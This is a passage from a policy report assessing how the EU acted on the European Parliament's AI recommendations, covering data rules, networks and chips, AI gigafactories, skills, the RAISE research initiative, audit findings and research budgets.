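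Data protection authorities had opposed the new definition. White quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, who warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Supporters can cite a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal for a recipient who cannot trace the people behind it. But whether a recipient can trace them depends on the available tools, which keep improving. Parliament's warning about re-identification therefore supports the Council's caution.

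Business groups think the Council gave up too much. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat from simplifying GDPR rules a step in entirely the wrong direction. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a few of the data provisions simplify the law, but more would work against the Commission's stated aims.

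It is hard to say who is right about the costs, because the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment, as Turki also points out. In paragraph 123, Parliament had urged the Commission to carry out in-depth assessments before making new digital proposals.

The Council cannot negotiate a final text until Parliament has a position. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of the amendments that members have tabled. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, Parliament has paused its talks over a split inside the EPP, Voss's group.

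### Networks and chips

Parliament's first infrastructure request was for 5G mobile coverage of all urban areas by 2030. In 2022 it reported that 5G reached 25% of people in the EU, against 76% in the US. The Commission had already set a broader target of covering all populated areas by 2030. The Commission's 2025 Digital Decade report put coverage at about 94% of households at the end of 2024, but that figure counts any 5G signal. The mid-range frequencies that make 5G much faster than 4G reached only about two-thirds of households.

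Progress on fibre has been slower. Parliament wanted a clear plan for rural areas, more lending from the EIB, and more than the €2.07 billion the EU had set aside for digital networks. By the end of 2024 fibre reached about 69% of households, while the EU's target for 2030 is gigabit speeds for everyone. For AI, these networks matter mostly to the people and firms that use it. They do little to help a company train a large model, which requires many chips at one site or a few closely linked sites.

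Parliament welcomed the Commission's plan to reduce dependence on foreign chip suppliers but warned that the industry might build too many factories. Under the Chips Act, the EU aims for 20% of the world market by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission forecast of only 11.7%. The chips that train the largest AI models still come mainly from American designers and Asian factories.

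### From edge computing to gigafactories

Parliament expected AI to move away from large data centres. In paragraph 174 it called for edge computing, which processes data near where it arises, such as in a car or on a factory floor. It acknowledged that this might use more resources, because many small sites cannot share equipment as efficiently as one large site. Parliament may have preferred edge computing because it saw AI as a set of narrow tools. A small model that inspects parts can run beside the production line, but training a general model takes thousands of processors working together.

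EU policy has since turned towards large centres. The EU first built AI factories, which are computing centres and support services attached to its public supercomputers. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counts 19 of them. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven much larger AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their minimum sizes as 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. Edge computing remains part of EU policy, and EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that buys the EU's supercomputers, allows a gigafactory to spread over several locations, even in different countries. But a few distributed training centres are far from the decentralised system Parliament had in mind.

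Most of the money is uncertain. The headline total is €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its members and the rest from private investors. Open Future found a firm EU commitment of only about €1 billion, which governments are expected to match. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each of the three largest projects could receive up to €200 million from the EU in its first phase and €800 million in its second. The second phases alone could cost the EU €2.4 billion, so they depend on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

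The EU has not chosen any sites. Eighteen Member States had joined the procurement by the summer, according to european.cloud (2026). The original deadline for bids was 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Holland High Tech says each site must be running within 18 months of its contract's signing. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave a goal of mid-2028, which will be hard to meet now that the deadline has been extended. The largest sites may still be incomplete at that point, since Agence Europe reports they need only 40,000 of their 100,000 chips in the first phase.

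The gigafactories would also leave the EU dependent on American suppliers. According to cde.ual.es, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure chips, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the US. Builders may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups. Owning the gigafactories gives Europe some control over who can use the computers and on what terms, but would help little if the US restricted the supply of new chips.

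Stan reports that the seven sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power. That increase looks smaller beside the American company xAI's Memphis complex, which already had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Doubling Europe's capacity would not raise its share if the rest of the world doubled its own in the same period.

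### Energy

Parliament wanted digital infrastructure to be climate-neutral by 2030. It also asked data centres to publish their environmental performance, and wanted the EU to tie its AI funding to such measures. The EU now requires data centres above a certain size to report their energy and water use, under a law the Commission had proposed in 2021. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. But no EU law requires data centres to be climate-neutral by 2030, though the industry has made a voluntary pledge to reach that goal.

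The gigafactories make the goal harder to reach. NVIDIA's GB200 racks hold 72 AI chips and draw about 120 kilowatts. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would need roughly 170 megawatts, and all seven sites at their minimum size would need about one gigawatt, excluding cooling. Running continuously, they would use almost nine terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The builders will need locations where the grid can supply that much power, and whether the sites add to emissions will depend largely on how much new clean generation is built alongside them.

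## Recommendations on skills, research and public investment, and what followed

Parliament's other economic recommendations cover skills and research (paragraphs 194 to 223) and industrial strategy (paragraphs 254 to 264). The EU has less power in these areas than over rules and data, because Member States run schools and universities, and companies do most of the research. The Commission has launched measures similar to many that Parliament requested, but research spending has not risen as a share of the economy, and much of the money announced for AI comes from programmes that already existed.

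### Skills and the shortage of specialists

Parliament's most measurable request was for 20 million ICT specialists by 2030, a target the Commission had set in 2021. ICT specialists are people whose main job is building or running information and communication technology, so the count includes network technicians as well as AI researchers. The target already looked unlikely in 2022. The EU had 7.8 million specialists in 2019, and their number had been growing by 4.2% a year. At that rate, the EU would have about 12.3 million in 2030. Reaching 20 million required annual growth of 8.9%.

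By 2025 the number had reached 10.45 million, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025*. Growth has averaged about 5% a year since 2019, but it fell to 2.6% in 2025. The EU would now need almost 14% a year to reach its target. In *IT sector in focus*, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, expects a shortfall of some 5 million at the current rate of growth. This looks optimistic, because growth of 2.6% would leave the EU about 8 million short, and even 5% would leave it almost 7 million short.

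National figures suggest that the target was never realistic. Eurofound's press release on the same research, *EU set to miss ICT employment targets*, reports that ICT specialists make up 8.6% of employment in Sweden, the highest share, and 2.5% in Greece. If every EU country matched Sweden, the EU would have about 18 million specialists. Estonia doubled its share, from 3.4% to 7.2%, but this took thirteen years.

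Parliament wanted better pay and working conditions to keep AI talent in Europe. Eurofound attributes the general shortage of ICT specialists to education and training instead, and the supply of graduates is low. Misheva (2026), in *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, reports 2.7 ICT graduates per 1,000 young people in the EU in 2023, compared with 3.7 in the US and 4.6 in the UK. Eurofound also finds that ICT specialists rate their jobs better than average, although women in the field are less satisfied with their pay and get less paid training. But a survey of all ICT workers reveals little about the few leading AI researchers whom American companies recruit, and Parliament was right to treat their pay as a separate problem.

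For everyone else, Parliament asked for an AI skills framework and for AI teaching from primary school on. The Commission had added AI to its general list of digital skills in March 2022, before the vote. In May 2025, the Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, which was closer to what Parliament had asked for. Neither document is binding on schools.

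Parliament also complained that adults, especially those whose jobs were at risk, lacked systematic training. The Commission has since announced an AI skills academy. But Misheva reports that spending on digital skills still goes mainly to formal education and general inclusion, and that courses miss many of the people who need them most.

In 2022 Parliament put the share of people without basic digital skills at 42%. Comparing this with the 2025 figure would understate the progress, because Eurostat changed its measure in 2021. On the new measure, the share with these skills rose from 54% in 2021 to 60% in 2025. It should have reached 65.5% by 2025 to be on course for the EU's target of 80% in 2030, according to EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* (2026). The Commission now expects 68% in 2030 and 80% only in 2037. Misheva adds that the target predates the spread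 of AI, so people counted as having basic skills may still lack the skills they need.

On migration, Parliament wanted an EU talent pool, a website that matches foreign jobseekers with European employers. The Commission proposed one in November 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the law two years later. The law largely matches what Parliament requested, but each country can choose whether to take part. Parliament also wanted to widen the Blue Card, the EU's work permit for skilled migrants. A reform of October 2021 had already opened it to experienced ICT workers without a degree. In February 2026 the EU launched a pilot office in India to help attract skilled workers. These measures make it easier to apply, but national governments still decide how many workers from outside the EU to admit.

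The EU has only partly met Parliament's request for a law on AI at work. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 limits automated decisions about workers, but it covers only platform jobs such as food delivery and ride-hailing. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, before the AIDA report.

### From AI lighthouses to RAISE

Parliament wanted Europe's best AI research centres to form "lighthouses", allied under a shared research plan. The lighthouses would build on ELLIS and CLAIRE, two networks that European researchers founded in 2018, and would attract foreign scientists and private money. Voss told Science|Business, in *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022), that lighthouses could also test new products across borders without facing the usual fragmented rules. The Commission was already building a network of excellence centres. The European Lighthouse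 on Secure and Safe AI, which grew out of ELLIS, began work in September 2022.

In November 2025, the Commission launched a more ambitious version, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) describes a virtual institute that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, a reference to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. RAISE is closer to Parliament's lighthouses than to CERN, because it links existing centres and has no laboratory of its own.

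Parliament wanted the lighthouses to pursue excellence in AI research itself, while much of RAISE is about using AI in other sciences. Commission officials hope Europe can lead there after falling behind in large language models, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). The pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Planned calls include €30 million for models in fields such as materials science and climate research, and €32 million for laboratory automation. The Commission plans to spend a further €600 million from Horizon Europe, more than five times the pilot's funding, on computing time for researchers at the gigafactories.

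Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who spoke at the launch summit, said that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small" and that he still could not tell what RAISE was. University associations liked the plan but wanted more money. Timing may be a bigger problem than the amount of funding, because AI changes quickly and Science|Business reported that most projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

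Parliament had asked for simpler grant applications and more predictable funding. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, raised a different problem at the summit. She said researchers had designed the Horizon Europe projects then running before ChatGPT appeared and had little freedom to change them. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, wants to let scientists change direction during a project.

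RAISE was still a pilot at the end of August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting its academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon*, 2026). In October, companies and foundations including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind pledged support, which could include computing time, AI models and software licences (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). Mistral and CERN also plan to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics. Such help is useful, but free access to a supplier's products is not the "substantial private investment" that Parliament expected lighthouses to bring.

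Parliament's call for more university posts has had a modest response. RAISE sets aside €75 million for research networks and doctoral training, which will pay for some young researchers but will create few permanent jobs, since those depend mostly on national budgets.

The EU spent 2.32% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, against a goal of 3% and the 3.08% that Parliament gave for the US. By 2023 the EU's share had fallen to about 2.2%, partly because the pandemic had shrunk GDP in 2020 and so raised that year's ratio. Closing the gap to 3% would take roughly €135 billion more each year, about ten times the annual budget of Horizon Europe. Any plausible increase in EU funding would fall short without much higher spending by companies and national governments.

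### How Parliament wanted the EU to invest

Parliament asked for more public money but warned in paragraph 258 that "excessive undirected investment programmes" could distort the use of capital. For example, a government might pay for AI computing centres before finding out who will rent them. The centres would compete with private firms for chips and engineers, raising costs for projects that already have customers. If the expected users never came, the chips would lose most of their value within a few years and the government would be unable to recover its investment. The gigafactories carry the same risk.

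Parliament wanted the Commission to study Europe's strengths, weaknesses and dependencies, merge its many existing initiatives, and then draw up a ten-year AI industry strategy with performance indicators and yearly updates. The closest equivalent is the Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which promotes AI in public services and in industries such as health care, energy and manufacturing, but covers only the next few years. The yearly Digital Decade reports track how many firms use AI, but the Commission had proposed those reports before Parliament's vote.

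Parliament also wanted small firms to have better access to public contracts, and it wanted a capital markets union, which would make it easier to invest across EU borders. The EU had been pursuing a capital markets union since 2015, and in March 2025 the Commission relaunched it as the "savings and investments union". It could matter more to AI start-ups than any grant programme, since European pension funds supply so little venture capital. The Commission has also promised to revise the EU's rules on public contracts.

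In May 2022, Science|Business reported a target of raising public and private investment in AI from €14 billion to €20 billion by the end of the decade. Parliament had not set this target, and the total appears in neither the adopted report nor Parliament's summary, *The future of AI*. The target comes from the Commission's 2018 AI plan, which called for €20 billion over 2018–2020 and then €20 billion a year for a decade. The €14 billion was probably the middle of the Commission research centre's estimate for 2020.

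### What the auditors found

In May 2024 the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, concluded that the EU had had little success developing its AI industry. The auditors called the investment targets vague and outdated, and said nobody had decided how much each country should contribute. EU spending on AI research had grown, but it had not attracted much more private money.

The details support Parliament's warning about undirected spending. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), three EU bodies or programmes each paid for classifications of AI without coordinating. One project on cybersecurity for autonomous cars expanded its plan for using the results from 8 pages to 117 but brought nothing to market. AI projects under Horizon 2020, the research programme before Horizon Europe, produced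 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, compared with 0.87 for the whole programme. The patent figure is weaker evidence because AI researchers often publish their methods or release them as open-source software.

The auditors and the Commission also disagreed about how much the EU had spent. The auditors found that AI funding in 2021–22 fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target because Horizon Europe started late. The Commission's formal reply (European Commission, 2024) puts the total for the same two years at more than €3 billion. The two bodies probably counted different things. The Commission's figure is money offered in calls for proposals, and its newer labelling system identifies AI in every part of Horizon Europe.

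The European Commission's figure for start-ups also calls for caution. The Commission says that the European Innovation Council, which funds risky new technology, invested €550 million of equity in AI companies between 2018 and 2023. Elsewhere in the same reply, it reports €105 million for 2019–20 and €440 million for 2021–23, but both sums include grants.

The Commission agreed to set a new investment target and accepted that the one from 2018 could "no longer serve as a benchmark". But it refused to adopt AI-specific indicators or to label AI spending across the whole EU budget, arguing that the technology changes too fast and that reporting would burden recipients. This comes close to rejecting what Parliament had wanted in paragraph 257. The Council of the EU agreed with the auditors on measurable indicators, provided they created no extra burden. But Agence Europe's *EU Council wants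 "more investment" in AI* reports that national governments thought the necessary increase could come from within the existing EU budget.

### Announced, committed and spent

Larger sums came after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024. Draghi named many of the same weaknesses as AIDA, including a fragmented market and scarce risk capital. But he also estimated that the EU needed €750–800 billion more investment a year across the economy, and wanted governments to borrow jointly for some of it. Parliament's roadmap had proposed neither a total nor a new source of money.

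In February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, through which she hoped to raise €200 billion from many investors, with most of the money coming from sources other than the EU itself.

| Initiative | Headline sum | What the sum consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-up package, January 2024 | About €4 billion by 2027 | €2.1 billion for AI factories; €1 billion expected from other investors; most of the rest from existing EU programmes |
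| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | €150 billion in private pledges and €50 billion in public money, at first from existing programmes |
| Apply AI, October 2025 | About €1 billion | Money from existing programmes |
| RAISE pilot, November 2025 | €107 million | Horizon Europe calls, mostly for 2026–27 |

None of these figures measures spending. The EU commits the money in a funding call only when it signs a contract, and it then pays for the work over several years. There is no complete figure for what the EU has paid out for AI, because the Commission does not label AI spending across its budget.

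Horizon Europe offers the best available evidence of whether EU funding for AI research grew. With RAISE, the Commission said it aimed to double the programme's yearly investment in AI to over €3 billion, which implies about €1.5 billion in 2025. The €3 billion it claimed for 2021–22 averages the same amount per year, although that sum also includes Digital Europe, the programme for putting digital technology into use. If both figures are right, funding grew little in the three years after Parliament asked for more. The doubled amount would take almost a quarter of Horizon Europe's current budget, leaving less for other fields unless the whole programme grows.

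Horizon Europe has not grown so far. It lost €2.1 billion in a 2024 revision of the EU budget. It has about €13 billion for 2026, and the Commission proposed €12.8 billion for 2027. Governments wanted to cut that to about €12.6 billion, according to Il Foglio's *Cutting funding for Horizon Europe means losing ground in international competition* (2026). Parliament usually resists such cuts. In the previous year's talks, it turned a proposed cut of €211 million into a €20 million increase, according to Science|Business' *EU governments say they want to reduce spending*.

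Parliament had requested a bigger Digital Europe programme, and it got one, but with less money for AI and skills. In 2023 the Chips Act raised the programme's total budget from €7.6 billion to €8.2 billion and reserved almost €1.6 billion for chips. To make room, lawmakers cut the AI budget from €2.06 billion to €1.66 billion and the budget for advanced digital skills from €577 million to €507 million.

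### The 2028–2034 budget

The next long-term budget could bring a much bigger increase. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, up from €93.5 billion, alongside a new competitiveness fund that would absorb Digital Europe. Together they come to €409 billion, according to Science|Business' *Horizon Europe is set to continue after 2027 with an enhanced budget*. Parliament wants €200 billion for research, the amount Draghi had recommended. The Council's presidency suggested about €168 billion, 4% less than the Commission, according to Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme*. Research is easy to cut in these talks because, unlike farm or regional funds, it guarantees no country a return.

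In June 2026 governments agreed on most of the rules for the new research programme but left its budget to the talks on overall EU spending, according to Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10* (2026). The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reports that on 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, presented a compromise that would cut the Commission's overall proposal by 10%. If the cut were spread evenly, research would get about €158 billion, still far more than today in cash terms. But the summit later that month ended without a deal, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). Until leaders and Parliament agree, the Commission cannot say how much it will have for RAISE after the pilot or for the later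 phases of the gigafactories.
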